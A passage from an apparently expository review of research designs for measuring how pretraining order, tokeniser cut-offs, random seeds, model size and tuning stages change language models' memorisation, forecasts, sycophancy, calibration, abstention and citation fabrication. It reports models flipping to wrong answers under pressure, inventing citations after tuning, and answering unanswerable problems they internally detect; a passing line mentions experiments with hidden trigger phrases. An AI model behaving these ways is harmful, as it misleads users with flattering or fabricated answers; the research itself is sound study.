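Parallel trends is a credible assumption here because the training data was shuffled. Each block is a random sample of the same text, so without training on it the model would, on average, have improved on it as much as on any other block. The held-out text is a slightly worse match because Lesci and colleagues used the Pythia models trained on a deduplicated corpus, and EleutherAI had removed near-duplicates only from the training text. Subtracting each group's starting level removes any constant difference this causes. Blocks the model had not yet trained on would be a closer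 comparison group, since the same shuffle selected them.

The subtraction also makes the estimate more precise, because some passages are much harder to predict than others at every checkpoint and subtracting removes much of that variation. If passages' log-likelihoods before and after training have a correlation of 0.9, the difference-in-differences estimate has a fifth of the variance of a comparison between trained and held-out text at one checkpoint.

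Lesci and colleagues report results for six model sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They left out the 2.8B model because its checkpoints might not match the published order. The immediate effect of seeing a passage was largest early in training and followed the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights and falls over most of the run. Much of the effect then faded, levelling off about 25,000 steps (some 52 billion tokens) later. For many early blocks, it was no longer statistically detectable at the end of the first pass through the data. The last blocks had the strongest remaining effect. Larger models memorised more and for longer, while the 70M model showed no lasting memorisation.

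Biderman and colleagues had earlier found that a sequence's position in training made no difference to whether Pythia memorised it. Lesci and colleagues suspect that the two studies disagree because they measured memorisation differently. Their checks give this some support. In the 410M model, the immediate effect appeared in log-likelihood but was mostly absent from the share of tokens predicted correctly.

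Later experiments also suggest that a passage's position in the training run affects how well the model memorises it. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained six 1B models with extra passages inserted only during a chosen part of the run. The model given the passages only in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end of training, whereas the one given them only in the last quarter memorised more than a model given them throughout.

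A trace of the training order remains even after other people train the model further. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models. They correlated the likelihood each model assigned to training passages with the passages' positions in the base model's training order. Because that order is random, an unrelated model should show no correlation, whatever the text contains. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. As a control, they tested a 6.9B Pythia model trained on a different shuffle of the data, and its correlation with the original order was close to zero. The same test could identify the base model behind some of the leaderboard entries that Jin and colleagues could not trace, but only if the base model's developer had published the training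 order.

The shuffle shows that position matters, but not why. Within one run, every passage seen at step 20,000 is trained on at the same learning rate, so the effects of position and learning rate can't be separated. Lesci and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate overwrites earlier text and a low one preserves it. Testing that would take a second run with a different learning rate schedule.

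Their comparison between sizes is less well supported than their comparison between blocks. All Pythia models saw the same text in the same order, but Biderman and colleagues set the learning rate at 10 × 10⁻⁴ for the 70M model and 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ for the 12B model. If high learning rates do overwrite earlier text, part of the 70M model's forgetting may come from its higher learning rate. Depth also does not rise steadily with size, since the 410M model has 24 layers and the 1B model has 16.

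### A cut-off in the tokeniser's vocabulary

An arbitrary cut-off can serve the same purpose as random assignment. A tokeniser can use only the pieces in its fixed vocabulary. The common byte-pair method starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair into a new piece until the vocabulary reaches a preset size. With a limit of 32,000, the 31,990th piece is included and the 32,010th is not, although they are about equally common.

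In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) used a natural experiment to estimate how including a piece of text in the tokeniser's vocabulary changes the probability a model gives to its characters. If "hello" is in the vocabulary, the model predicts it as one token. Otherwise it may have to predict "he" and then "llo". A perfect model would give the word the same probability either way.

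Their method, *regression discontinuity*, fits a line with a jump in it:

Y_v = α + β · rank_v + ψ · W_v + error

Y_v is the average log-probability of the characters in piece v across the contexts where they occur, and W_v is 1 if the piece is in the vocabulary and 0 if it is not. The sloping line accounts for gradual changes as pieces become rarer, and ψ is the jump at the cut-off. This jump is the causal effect of including a piece in the vocabulary if nothing else changes abruptly at that point. The assumption is reasonable because developers set the vocabulary size without looking at which pieces fall just inside or outside it.

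In a model with 57 million parameters, the average log-probability was −7.72 for pieces just inside the vocabulary and −10.60 for those just outside. This jump of 2.88 makes the characters more than 17 times as probable. The jump was about 1, or a factor of 2.7, in a model with 850 million parameters, and similar in one with 340 million. The estimate was unstable with fewer than 500 pieces in the window but stable with at least 1,000 on each side.

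Strictly, the result applies only to pieces near the cut-off. The 17-fold effect also makes it risky to compare probabilities across model families, because the same answer may be one token in one model and two in another. The second model could then assign the answer a lower probability even if both have learned it equally well.

Lesci and colleagues had to train their own models for this study because even Pythia and OLMo have no published list of the candidate tokens that narrowly missed the vocabulary. Similar information is missing for other cut-offs. For example, many developers keep only web pages that score above some threshold on a quality filter. If they published the scores of pages on both sides of the threshold, outsiders could ask a model about facts found only on pages just above it and facts found only on pages just below it. Comparing how often the model declines to answer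 in each case would measure how including a page in pretraining affects abstention on its contents.

### Variation between random seeds

Every released model also depends on its *random seed*, a number that determines the initial weights and the order of the training data. A different seed would have produced a somewhat different model from the same recipe. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measured this variation by training Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds per size. Including the originals, this gives ten runs per size.

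Average accuracy was similar from seed to seed, but individual answers were not. Van der Wal and colleagues compared answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Between seeds, it ended up at about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular options, a score of 0.5 means two models give the same answer 62.5% of the time.

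Nobody has published the equivalent figure for abstention. If it were also 0.5, and two runs of one recipe each declined 300 of 1,000 questions, both would decline the same 195, and each would decline another 105 that the other answered. The data from the *Nature* study would allow researchers to follow individual questions from one release to the next, but many questions could move between avoided and wrong answers even if the developer had changed only the seed.

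Two of the ten runs at 410M also had spikes in training loss and drops in accuracy, while no run at the other four sizes stood out in this way. A researcher with only one 410M model would have had a one-in-five chance of studying an outlier, and could easily have blamed its poor scores on its size. Scores on gender bias tests also varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues think this reflects unreliable benchmarks more than real differences in bias, but a noisy benchmark can make a comparison between two models just as misleading.

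This variation makes every comparison between sizes more uncertain. If abstention had a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of 4.2 points, so an 8-point gap between a small and a large base model could be chance. Comparing a base model with its own tuned version is safer because both share the same pretraining run, but tuning also involves random choices. PolyPythias contains no tuned models, and its largest model is very small by current standards. Van der Wal and colleagues mention another group that trained ten 7B models with different seeds, but the intermediate checkpoints are not public.

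### Why size and tuning are out of reach

Every passage in a training run goes through a model of the same size, so no passage can serve as an untreated case. Comparing sizes means comparing runs, and developers don't assign those sizes at random. Preference tuning has the same problem because it changes the whole model after pretraining has ended, so thousands of passages count as a single unit.

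For Hubble, Wei and colleagues trained eight core models, one for each combination of two sizes (1B and 8B), two amounts of text (100 billion and 500 billion tokens) and two versions of the text, with and without inserted passages. They decided at random how often each passage would appear, from not at all to 256 times, so the evidence for the effect of repetition comes from many passages. The 8B models memorised passages after fewer repetitions than the 1B models, but this finding is based on one run per combination.

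The randomly inserted passages, some of which are biographies of made-up people, could be useful for studying abstention. When a biography had appeared 16 times in the training data and the prompt supplied most of it, the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens could almost always fill in a missing detail. A researcher could tune this model to answer questions, then compare how often it declines to give the birthplaces of people whose biographies appeared 0, 16 or 256 times. The difference would be the causal effect of exposure on abstention, but it would not show whether the tuning had made the model more willing to guess overall.

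The memorisation design has a related limitation. It subtracts any change that affects trained and held-out text equally, so it cannot detect a general habit. If one batch of tuning examples taught a model to say "I don't know" to every hard question, abstention would rise equally on the hard questions in that batch and on all others, and the estimated effect would be zero.

### Release practices that would randomise tuning

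The smallest step would be for developers to publish the order of the tuning data and several checkpoints from the tuning run. Kuditipudi and colleagues point out that their test works within any phase of training whose data the developer has shuffled, including post-training. Outsiders could check whether the model had moved further towards the preferred answer in comparisons it had already seen than in those it had not yet seen. As with pretraining, they would learn how each comparison affected the model's answers to its own prompt, but little about its effect on answers to other prompts.

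A developer could learn more by randomising by topic. It could list 200 topics, draw 100 at random, include examples of abstention only for those, and publish the list. Suppose the tuned model then declined 30% of unanswerable questions on the chosen topics and 22% on the rest. The 8-point difference would be the effect of having examples on the topic itself. The examples might also have raised abstention on the other 100 topics, but this comparison can't show by how much.

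The developer would have to randomise complete tuning runs to measure the whole effect. It could tune one base checkpoint eight times with different seeds, pick four of the runs at random to receive comparisons that favour confident answers, and release all eight models. There are 70 ways to choose four runs from eight, so if the four treated models all abstained less than the other four, a permutation test would give a two-sided p-value of 2/70, or about 0.03. Repeating this at a second size would show whether the effect differs between the two base models. The runs would take modest compute compared with pretraining. Tuning the smaller BLOOMZ models, for instance, used less than 3% as many tokens as pretraining them.

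Developers could save money by testing several ingredients in one run. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) fitted ten experiments into a single pretraining run of 210 billion tokens by altering 1.8% of the data. They reproduced the results of five earlier studies with little change in the model's overall performance. They also used short training runs from existing checkpoints to test whether the experiments affected one another, and found negligible interactions. But most of these experiments dealt with separate things, such as invented facts, leaked test questions and hidden trigger phrases. Examples of abstention, comparisons that reward confidence and safety data all affect whether a model answers or declines, so they are much more likely to interact. A developer would need to test each ingredient alone as well as in combination, in separate runs.

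## Size and tuning crossed within one model family

Even without randomised tuning runs, researchers can compare base and tuned models at two or more sizes within one family to see whether tuning affects small and large models in the same way.

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, in which 11 of the 99 entries won prizes. In one winning task, a model must repeat a sentence exactly, including a deliberate error such as "prios" for "priors". Small models usually copied the error, while larger ones corrected it more often. Performance fell more steeply with size in two tuned series, one that Anthropic had trained with RLHF and one of GPT-3 models that OpenAI had fine-tuned on outputs people rated highly. This surprised McKenzie and colleagues, since such tuning is meant to make models follow instructions.

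On other tasks, tuning seemed to help. Among the larger models, only GPT-4 and the tuned GPT-3 models ever broke a repeating pattern when told to. The prompts were not in the dialogue format that Anthropic's tuned models expected, so format may partly explain the Anthropic results.

### Epidemic forecasts from four Llama models

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, crossed size with tuning in Meta's Llama 3.1 by testing the base and Instruct models at both 70 and 405 billion parameters. All four models forecast the same 100 simulated epidemics, in which infections grow exponentially until a public-health measure cuts transmission sometime between day 70 and day 149. Each prompt contained only the first 60 days, as a row of plain numbers for the model to continue. They drew ten continuations per model for each epidemic and compared them with the true figures 16,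 90 and 210 days ahead. As a control, they repeated the test on 100 series that rise in a straight line throughout.

They scored the forecasts with the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which measures how far a whole spread of predictions lies from the outcome, in the units of the series. If all ten continuations gave 500 cases and 400 occurred, the score would be 100, the ordinary error. When the continuations disagree, the score gives some credit for the spread, but a few absurdly high values still make it very large. Lower scores are better. At 210 days they were:

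| Model | Epidemics, median | Epidemics, trimmed mean | Linear series, trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B base | 190 | 3,100 | 6.04 |
| 70B tuned | 230 | 1.1 million | 7.25 |
| 405B base | 680 | 67,000 | 5.77 |
| 405B tuned | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.77 |

(The trimmed mean leaves out the most extreme tenth of the series at each end.)

Size made the forecasts worse even without tuning. From the 70B to the 405B base model, the median error rose 3.6-fold and the trimmed mean error rose 22-fold. Tuning multiplied the median error by only 1.2 at 70B, but by 34 at 405B. The interaction between size and tuning was highly significant for both the raw errors and their logarithms. Its magnitude is much less certain than its direction, because tuning's multiplier was about 28 times larger at 405B when calculated from medians, but more than a billion times larger when calculated from trimmed means.

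Merrill and colleagues also reported the share of epidemics in which the tuned model's error was at least ten times its base model's. This share was 41% at 70B and 63% at 405B for 210 days, 27% and 51% for 90 days, and zero at both sizes for 16 days. With ten continuations and errors this variable, some tenfold gaps would arise by chance in either direction. The paper's tables omit the share of epidemics in which the base model's error was at least ten times the tuned model's, which would have been a useful baseline.

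The errors become so large because the models keep extending the exponential growth. A series that grows by 20% a day grows about 4 × 10¹⁶-fold in 210 days, but no simulated population had more than a million people. The prompt did not indicate that the numbers were infections or that they had a ceiling. The huge errors therefore result partly from the models' skill at spotting and continuing a pattern.

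On the linear series, tuning raised the 70B model's error by 20% and left the 405B model's unchanged, a small interaction in the opposite direction. Merrill and colleagues call this control null because no series showed a tenfold increase at either size. The tuned models can therefore continue a row of numbers without a chat template, so the plain format alone does not explain their failure on the epidemics. But the control lacks both the exponential growth and the crash, so it cannot show which of them matters. To separate the two, Merrill and colleagues used a wider panel of models from several companies. In that panel, more capable models forecast better on linear series with a crash, which suggests that the exponential growth matters.

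Merrill and colleagues state two limits. First, "post-training" here combines RLHF, instruction tuning, safety filtering and training in output format, and Meta released no checkpoints that would separate them. Second, they used number continuation to obtain forecasts from all four Llama models, because base models do not reliably produce the five percentiles in a fixed format that they asked for elsewhere in the study. They do not claim that the interaction would also appear with the percentile prompts.

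Merrill and colleagues also use the word "manipulates" for this design, but they chose among models that Meta had already trained. Meta used the 405B model to improve the smaller ones in post-training, so tuning may have meant something different at each size. The tiny p-values reflect the 100 epidemics, but the experiment covers only one model family and so provides only one estimate of the interaction between size and tuning.

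### The same forecasts under a threshold score

Whether more capable models forecast worse depends on how the forecasts are scored. In the wider panel, 28 models forecast quantities in a strategy game, such as a civilisation's treasury or territory. On the quantities prone to decline, CRPS got worse as general capability rose, with a rank correlation of −0.51 between capability and forecast quality. Merrill and colleagues converted the same forecasts into probabilities that each quantity would exceed its median outcome, and scored them with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and what happened (1 if the quantity exceeded the median, 0 if not). With this score the correlation was +0.50, so more capable models tended to forecast better.

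For example, forecasters A and B both give a 70% chance of 400 cases and a 30% chance of a higher number, 2,000 for A and 2 million for B. The outcome is 400. Both gave a 30% probability that cases would exceed 1,000, so each gets a Brier score of 0.3² = 0.09 on that question. CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. A scores 0.09 at each threshold from 400 to 2,000, for a total of 144, while B scores 0.09 at each threshold from 400 to 2 million, for a total of about 180,000.

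Both scores are valid, but they suit different decisions. A hospital that only needs to know whether its wards will overflow can use the threshold score, while one deciding how many beds to buy would care about B's 2 million. The more capable models in the panel were better calibrated at the top of the range. Outcomes should fall below a forecast's 90th percentile 90% of the time, but they did so only 61% of the time on average, and more often for more capable models. Merrill and colleagues report no threshold score for the four Llama models, so it is unclear whether the interaction between size and tuning would hold under that score.

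### Sycophancy, where tuning's effect changes direction

Researchers who test more than two model sizes can look for the size at which an effect reverses. In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) tested 56 open models of 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, including 23 pairs of a base model and its final tuned version. Each question offered the right answer and a plausible wrong one. When a model preferred the right answer, they added pressure towards the wrong one, such as an expert's endorsement or a bribe, and recorded whether the preference flipped.

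The tuned version flipped less often than its base model in 17 of the 23 pairs when each model faced the pressure that worked best on it. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the other was Qwen3-14B. Below 7 billion parameters, the median increase in flip rate from tuning was 42 points, and the median decrease was 9 points.

This reversal is clearer across the pooled models than within families. Only Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 switch once from harm to benefit as size increases. In the other four families, the effect switches back and forth, which could be chance because each size is a single training run.

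De Marez and colleagues explain the interaction by separating the right answer's initial lead from the push from the pressure, as Yao and colleagues do. The lead grew by a median of 2.9 log units from the smallest to the largest base model in a family, and by 7.7 in tuned models. In models of up to 2 billion parameters, tuning also strengthened the push relative to the usual spread of leads. Simulating base and tuned models with equal average leads and pushes removed about 80% of the variation attributed to the interaction.

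The questions differ less within a pair than between sizes, because each model faces only questions it can already answer and a larger model probably faces harder ones. On identical questions, tuning lowered the flip rate from 23.3% to 16.3%. This effect was clear when De Marez and colleagues treated the questions as the sample, but not when they treated the 23 pairs as the sample, because the direction of the change varied with size. The tuned models also received prompts in their chat format, while the base models received plain text, so the comparison includes any effect of format.

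### Human-likeness across sizes and generations

Tuning makes models worse at predicting people's responses at nearly every model size. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured the probability that models gave to each participant's actual responses. Base models from Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 3 almost always did better than the versions tuned for instructions, reasoning or images.

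The average differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning, 0.14 for reasoning and 0.07 for images. If the scores follow bell curves, a difference of 0.11 means that a random score from the tuned model is worse than a random score from the base model about 53% of the time.

Binz and colleagues gave both versions the same transcripts without a chat template, so only the weights differ within a pair. Adding the template made the tuned models even worse. Tuned models tend to concentrate their probability on one answer, which lowers their score on this measure when people's choices vary. Concentration alone would not change which answer ranks first, but the tuned models' top answers also matched the participants' choices less often. Shapira and colleagues, who tested pairs from 23 families, found that tuned models also did worse in bargaining and other repeated games.

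In instruction-tuned Qwen models, the average gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Binz and colleagues take this as a sign that newer post-training moves models further from human behaviour. However, the comparison holds pretraining constant only within each generation. The base models got better at predicting people from one generation to the next, so they had more accuracy to lose in tuning. The model sizes also differ, because Alibaba has not released the largest base models of its latest generations. If tuning reduces accuracy more in small models, leaving out the large ones would raise the average gap even if the tuning method had not changed. The instruction data in Qwen's pretraining, however, should narrow the gap.

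Further training does not always cause this loss. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on data from earlier psychology experiments. On tasks outside its training data, it predicted people's behaviour better than its starting model did, by 0.28 standard deviations.

### Errors that accumulate in long answers

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, varied size among eleven released chat models from the Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 families, without testing any base models. The models wrote long factual answers, and Claude checked each claim, in most cases by searching the web. Chakrabarti then fitted a logistic regression of whether a claim was supported on its position in the answer, with a separate intercept for each answer to absorb the difficulty of the topic. For Qwen3 on a set of 401 open-ended prompts, the fitted error rates are:

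| Parameters | Error rate at the start | Error rate at the end | Rise in points | Relative rise | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63.0% | 71.8% | 8.8 | 14% | 0.40 |
| 1.7B | 38.3% | 56.9% | 18.6 | 49% | 0.75 |
| 4B | 26.5% | 49.4% | 22.9 | 87% | 1.00 |
| 8B | 21.2% | 41.7% | 20.5 | 97% | 0.98 |
| 14B | 18.7% | 34.1% | 15.4 | 82% | 0.81 |
| 32B | 11.1% | 28.1% | 17.0 | 153% | 1.14 |

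Chakrabarti concludes from the relative rise that larger models are less reliable. But that measure divides by the starting error rate, which falls to about a sixth of its original level as model size increases. In percentage points, the rise is largest at 4B and smaller in the 14B and 32B models. The 32B model's errors accumulate faster than the 0.6B model's by all three measures, but even at the end of an answer it is wrong less than half as often. In OLMo 3, on a set of biographies, the relative rise was smaller in the larger model (25% compared with 63%), but the difference was too uncertain to establish that the trend reverses.

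An error also made another error more likely. In answers that contained both right and wrong claims, the 0.6B model's next claim was wrong 80% of the time after a wrong claim and 74% after a right one. For the 8B model, the figures were 50% and 29%. The ratio of the first rate to the second rose from 1.08 to 1.71 because the error rate fell faster after right claims than after wrong ones.

Chakrabarti attributes these trends to size because the architecture is the same within each family. In Qwen3, however, every model in the table except the 32B was distilled from a larger model. The relative rise jumps from 82% to 153% exactly where the training method changes. Without base models to compare, we cannot tell whether larger-scale pretraining or different tuning caused the jump.

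The study also includes a rough measure of abstention. On 64 requests for biographies, the three smallest Qwen3 models gave no checkable facts in at most 3% of their answers, while the three largest gave none in 11% to 14%. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite trend in older models, where avoidance fell. The difference is only a few answers per model, and some of the answers without checkable facts may have been unhelpful text rather than admissions of ignorance. These answers contribute no claims to the error rates, which favours the larger models if they gave such answers on the topics they knew least about.

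### How tuning's effect varies with size

Tuning made the larger Llama model's forecasts much worse but usually made larger models more resistant to pressure, so how size changes the effect of tuning depends on the behaviour measured. The limits of the scoring scale also affect comparisons between sizes. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) counts a maths problem as solved if at least one of 20 attempts is right. On Math-500, tuning raised the 3B Llama 3 model's score from 29% to 67%, while above 70 billion parameters base and tuned models were about level. On GSM8K, an easier set, the 70B base model scored 95.4% and its tuned version 91.5%. A model that already solves nearly every problem has little to gain, so a benefit that shrinks with size need not mean that tuning works differently in large models.

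Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, is closer to abstention and shows the same difficulty. It differs little across base models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, according to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), but the effect of tuning appears to vary with size. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy on a multiple-choice exam. In Gemma 3, the gap was at most 0.07 in every base model, but 0.66 in the tuned 1B model and 0.48 in the tuned 27B model.

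Accuracy rose from 14% to 48% between the two tuned models, so the larger model's smaller calibration gap may not mean that tuning does less harm at that size. If both models are overconfident at every confidence level, the gap equals average confidence minus accuracy, which puts their average confidence at about 80% and 96%. The larger model is more confident, but its gap is smaller because it is right more often. If both models declined to answer whenever their confidence fell below 90%, the larger one would probably abstain less, despite its better calibration score.

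Within one family, tuned models can also do better than base models on one task and worse on another. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), base Qwen3 models were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", while the tuned versions were much better at choosing between "is" and "are" when the choice required arithmetic. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* reports that base coding models did better than tuned ones at every size on one benchmark of filling in missing code, even in the family where other differences between base and tuned versions shrank as models grew.

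None of these studies measures abstention directly in both base and tuned models at several sizes, though AbstentionBench compares Llama models of different sizes. Small pairs take the least compute to test, but they can be a poor guide to large ones. A study of only the 70B Llama pair would have found that tuning had little effect on the median epidemic. The pairs in the *Nature* study are mostly small, so they may also be a poor guide to large ones.

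## Checkpoints saved after each tuning stage

With the checkpoints that Ai2 published for Tülu 3 and its OLMo models, outsiders can divide the net effect of tuning among its stages. In Tülu 3 these are supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). If A₀ is the base model's abstention rate and A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the rates after these stages, the whole change is

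A₃ − A₀ = (A₁ − A₀) + (A₂ − A₁) + (A₃ − A₂)

Each difference on the right is the causal effect of one stage on a model that already had the earlier ones, since nothing else changed the weights. A developer could combine three stages in 16 ways, counting different orders and omitted stages, and the Tülu 3 release covers four of them. It can't show what DPO would do to a base model, or what RLVR would do to a model that had skipped DPO. RLVR always comes last, so if abstention falls at that point, the cause could be the reward or further training on material without abstentions. Ai2 released an OLMo 3 model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, but developers rarely release models from a second training path like this.

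### A benchmark of questions to decline

*AbstentionBench* gives the fullest account of abstention across these stages. Researchers at Meta assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, plus answerable ones for comparison. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. Others leave the user's intent unclear or lack a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight when its owner asks how much of a drug to give at 5 mg per kilogram. The researchers made unanswerable mathematics and science questions by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary test problems.

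The main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. Precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were called for, was close to 1 for most models on most datasets, so the models rarely declined questions they should have answered.

The judge was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which agreed with hand labels 88% of the time. The researchers labelled 300 responses, used half to develop the judge and tested it on the rest. In the test, the judge found 83% of the abstentions, and its other scores imply that it wrongly marked about 9% of the remaining responses as abstentions. All 300 responses came from two finished chat models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, so the judge's accuracy on base models is unknown. The judge's prompt also included a label showing whether the question called for abstention. This could make the judge more likely to mark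 doubtful responses as abstentions on the questions used to calculate recall.

### Tülu 3 from stage to stage

Meta's own Instruct versions of the same Llama 3.1 base models offer a second recipe for comparison. These are the averages over all datasets:

| | Base | Supervised | DPO | RLVR | Meta's Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, recall | 44% | 43% | 53% | 51% | 66% |
| 70B, recall | 49% | 57% | 67% | 66% | 64% |
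| 8B, accuracy on answerable questions | 42% | 65% | 74% | 75% | 70% |
| 70B, accuracy on answerable questions | 50% | 70% | 79% | 79% | 74% |

DPO raised recall by 10 points at both sizes. Its effect is the most certain of the three steps' because the checkpoints before and after it use the same chat format and produce the same kind of text.

Supervised fine-tuning raised recall by 8 points in the 70B model and lowered it by 1 in the 8B model. In the 8B model, recall rose for most kinds of question but dropped sharply where the context lacked a necessary fact, as it does in 12 of the benchmark's 30 subsets. The Meta researchers suggest that Tülu's tuning data contain few such questions. The data do contain the training portion of CoCoNot, a dataset whose test questions make up seven of the subsets, so some of the gains may come from practice on similar questions. If both explanations are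 right, the results reflect Ai2's choice of examples more than the effect of supervised fine-tuning as a method.

The estimated change in abstention from the base model to the supervised fine-tuned model also depends heavily on the judge's errors. Suppose the judge catches 83% of abstentions from both 8B checkpoints and wrongly marks 9% of the tuned model's other responses as abstentions. If it makes the same errors on the base model, the true abstention rates are 47% before fine-tuning and 46% after. If it wrongly marks 25% of the base model's other responses, the base model's true rate is 33%, and fine-tuning raised abstention by 13 percentage points.

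RLVR lowered recall by 2 points in the 8B model and by 1 in the 70B model. The Meta researchers suspect that rewarding clear-cut correct answers unduly influences how a model handles uncertainty. That is plausible, and recall fell at both sizes, but the drops are small and each comes from a single training run. Another RLVR run from the same DPO checkpoint might differ by as much. A control would continue training that checkpoint for just as long on unrelated material.

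On the benchmark, Llama 3.1 Instruct's abstention recall was 66% at 8B parameters, 64% at 70B and 68% at 405B, and the researchers conclude from this that scale has almost no effect on abstention. The Tülu 3 results are evidence against this as a general rule. The 70B model's recall was 14 points higher than the 8B model's after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO, and 15 points higher after RLVR, compared with 5 points in the base models. The similar recall across Llama sizes therefore seems to come from Meta's tuning, which raised recall by 22 points in the 8B model and 15 in the 70B model. Meta also used its 405B model to improve the smaller ones, which may have made their recall more similar.

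### Further training for reasoning

The fall was much larger in models that other developers had tuned for long written reasoning. *AbstentionBench* compares two of these with the Instruct models they started from. Recall fell from 66% in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to 46% in DeepSeek's R1 Distill Llama 70B, and from 71% in Qwen2.5 32B Instruct to 43% in s1.1 32B. The paper reports the average drop as 24%, meaning percentage points. The relative drops were 30% and 39%.

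A shared parent rules out differences in architecture and pretraining, but the prompts also differed. The researchers let each reasoning model generate up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning, then inserted the words "Final Answer" to make it conclude. This cue, which the parent models did not receive, encourages an answer and could by itself reduce abstention. The comparison also doesn't show the effect of reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek made its Llama model by training it on R1's outputs.

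One experiment changed only the reasoning limit for s1.1, raising it from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Accuracy on answerable mathematics questions improved, while recall stayed level on one set of word problems and fell on another. Because the weights did not change, part of the drop may come from longer reasoning itself. The reasoning text often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer.

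Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, examined this gap in five reasoning models, using mathematics problems with missing or contradictory information. They instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. Some responses reached the 10,000-token limit without a conclusion. When Liu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning in these cases and asked for an answer, the models correctly abstained more than half the time. For most of the models, a simple classifier applied to the internal activations could distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems more than 80% of the time by the end of the reasoning. The models thus seem to detect many faulty problems that they still try to solve. But the experiment did not include the parent models, so training for reasoning may not have caused the gap.

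Abstention also rose with model size in these tests. It went from 21% to 37% between DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, and from 47% to 54% between Qwen3 8B and 14B. The prompt explicitly offered abstention as an option, which may explain some of the contrast with Meta's models, whose rate stayed flat.

### Fabricated citations in three lineages

Naboulsi also tested models after the same kinds of tuning stage, but measured how often they invented sources. The models were Tülu 3 8B, Tülu 3 70B and OLMo 2 13B. The 900 questions cover American federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third concern well-known works, a third real works with 2 to 49 citations, and a third works that do not exist. The study's headline estimate is that the share of responses with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% to 56.7%, but this applies only to the obscure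 real works.

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for about four fifths of the increase in the log-odds of fabrication. Compared with the base models, the odds were 10 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 17 times as high after preference tuning and still 17 times as high after the last stage. The three lineages are not fully independent, because OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 have nearly the same post-training recipe, as Moon notes.

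The base models' low fabrication rates also reflect how seldom they cite anything, because a response without citations counts as free of fabrication even when the prompt asked for sources. In Tülu 3 8B, the share of responses with a citation rose from 21% in the base model to 62%, 80% and 80% after the three tuning stages. In OLMo 2, it rose from 5% at the start to 76% at the end.

Before running any model, Naboulsi registered the prediction that fabrication would rise most steeply for obscure real works. The first results did not confirm this. The odds of fabrication rose 1.09 times as much per stage for obscure works as for well-known ones, with a 95% interval of 0.98 to 1.21. With only 12 of its 23 planned checkpoints, the study had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Naboulsi then added Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and the base and Instruct versions of Qwen2.5-72B, which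 raised that chance to 83%. With 15 checkpoints, the ratio was 0.93 (0.86 to 1.01), slightly in the opposite direction. Fabrication still rose overall, from 8.1% to 44.8% for obscure works.

The study's clearest result comes from changing the prompt while leaving the weights alone. These are the fitted rates for the original twelve checkpoints:

| | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for at least two citations | Change |
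|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| After any tuning stage | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The difference between the two changes is 47.8 points. Longer answers leave more room for citations, so Naboulsi also asked for an equally long answer without mentioning sources. The tuned models' rate was then 28 points lower than when the prompt asked for citations.

With fifteen checkpoints, the difference was still 41.5 points, but the decline among base models nearly disappeared. The Qwen2.5-72B base model rose from 47.8% to 71.7%, much as a tuned model would. Naboulsi could not explain this. If Alibaba mixed instruction data into the pretraining, as it did for Qwen2, this base model had already learned to comply with such requests.

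Another prompt stated that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing. It cut the share of responses with any citation from 68% to 32% across all twelve checkpoints, but still almost no responses stated outright that the model did not know.

### How far the citation rates can be trusted

Naboulsi first searched databases to decide whether each citation was real, then had a language model with web access check those the databases had not confirmed. After the first 16,500 citations, the share the model judged without looking anything up rose from 1.6% to 12.9%, and the share it called fabricated rose from 37% to 49%. The model later went back to looking up almost every citation, but the share it called fabricated stayed at about 50%.

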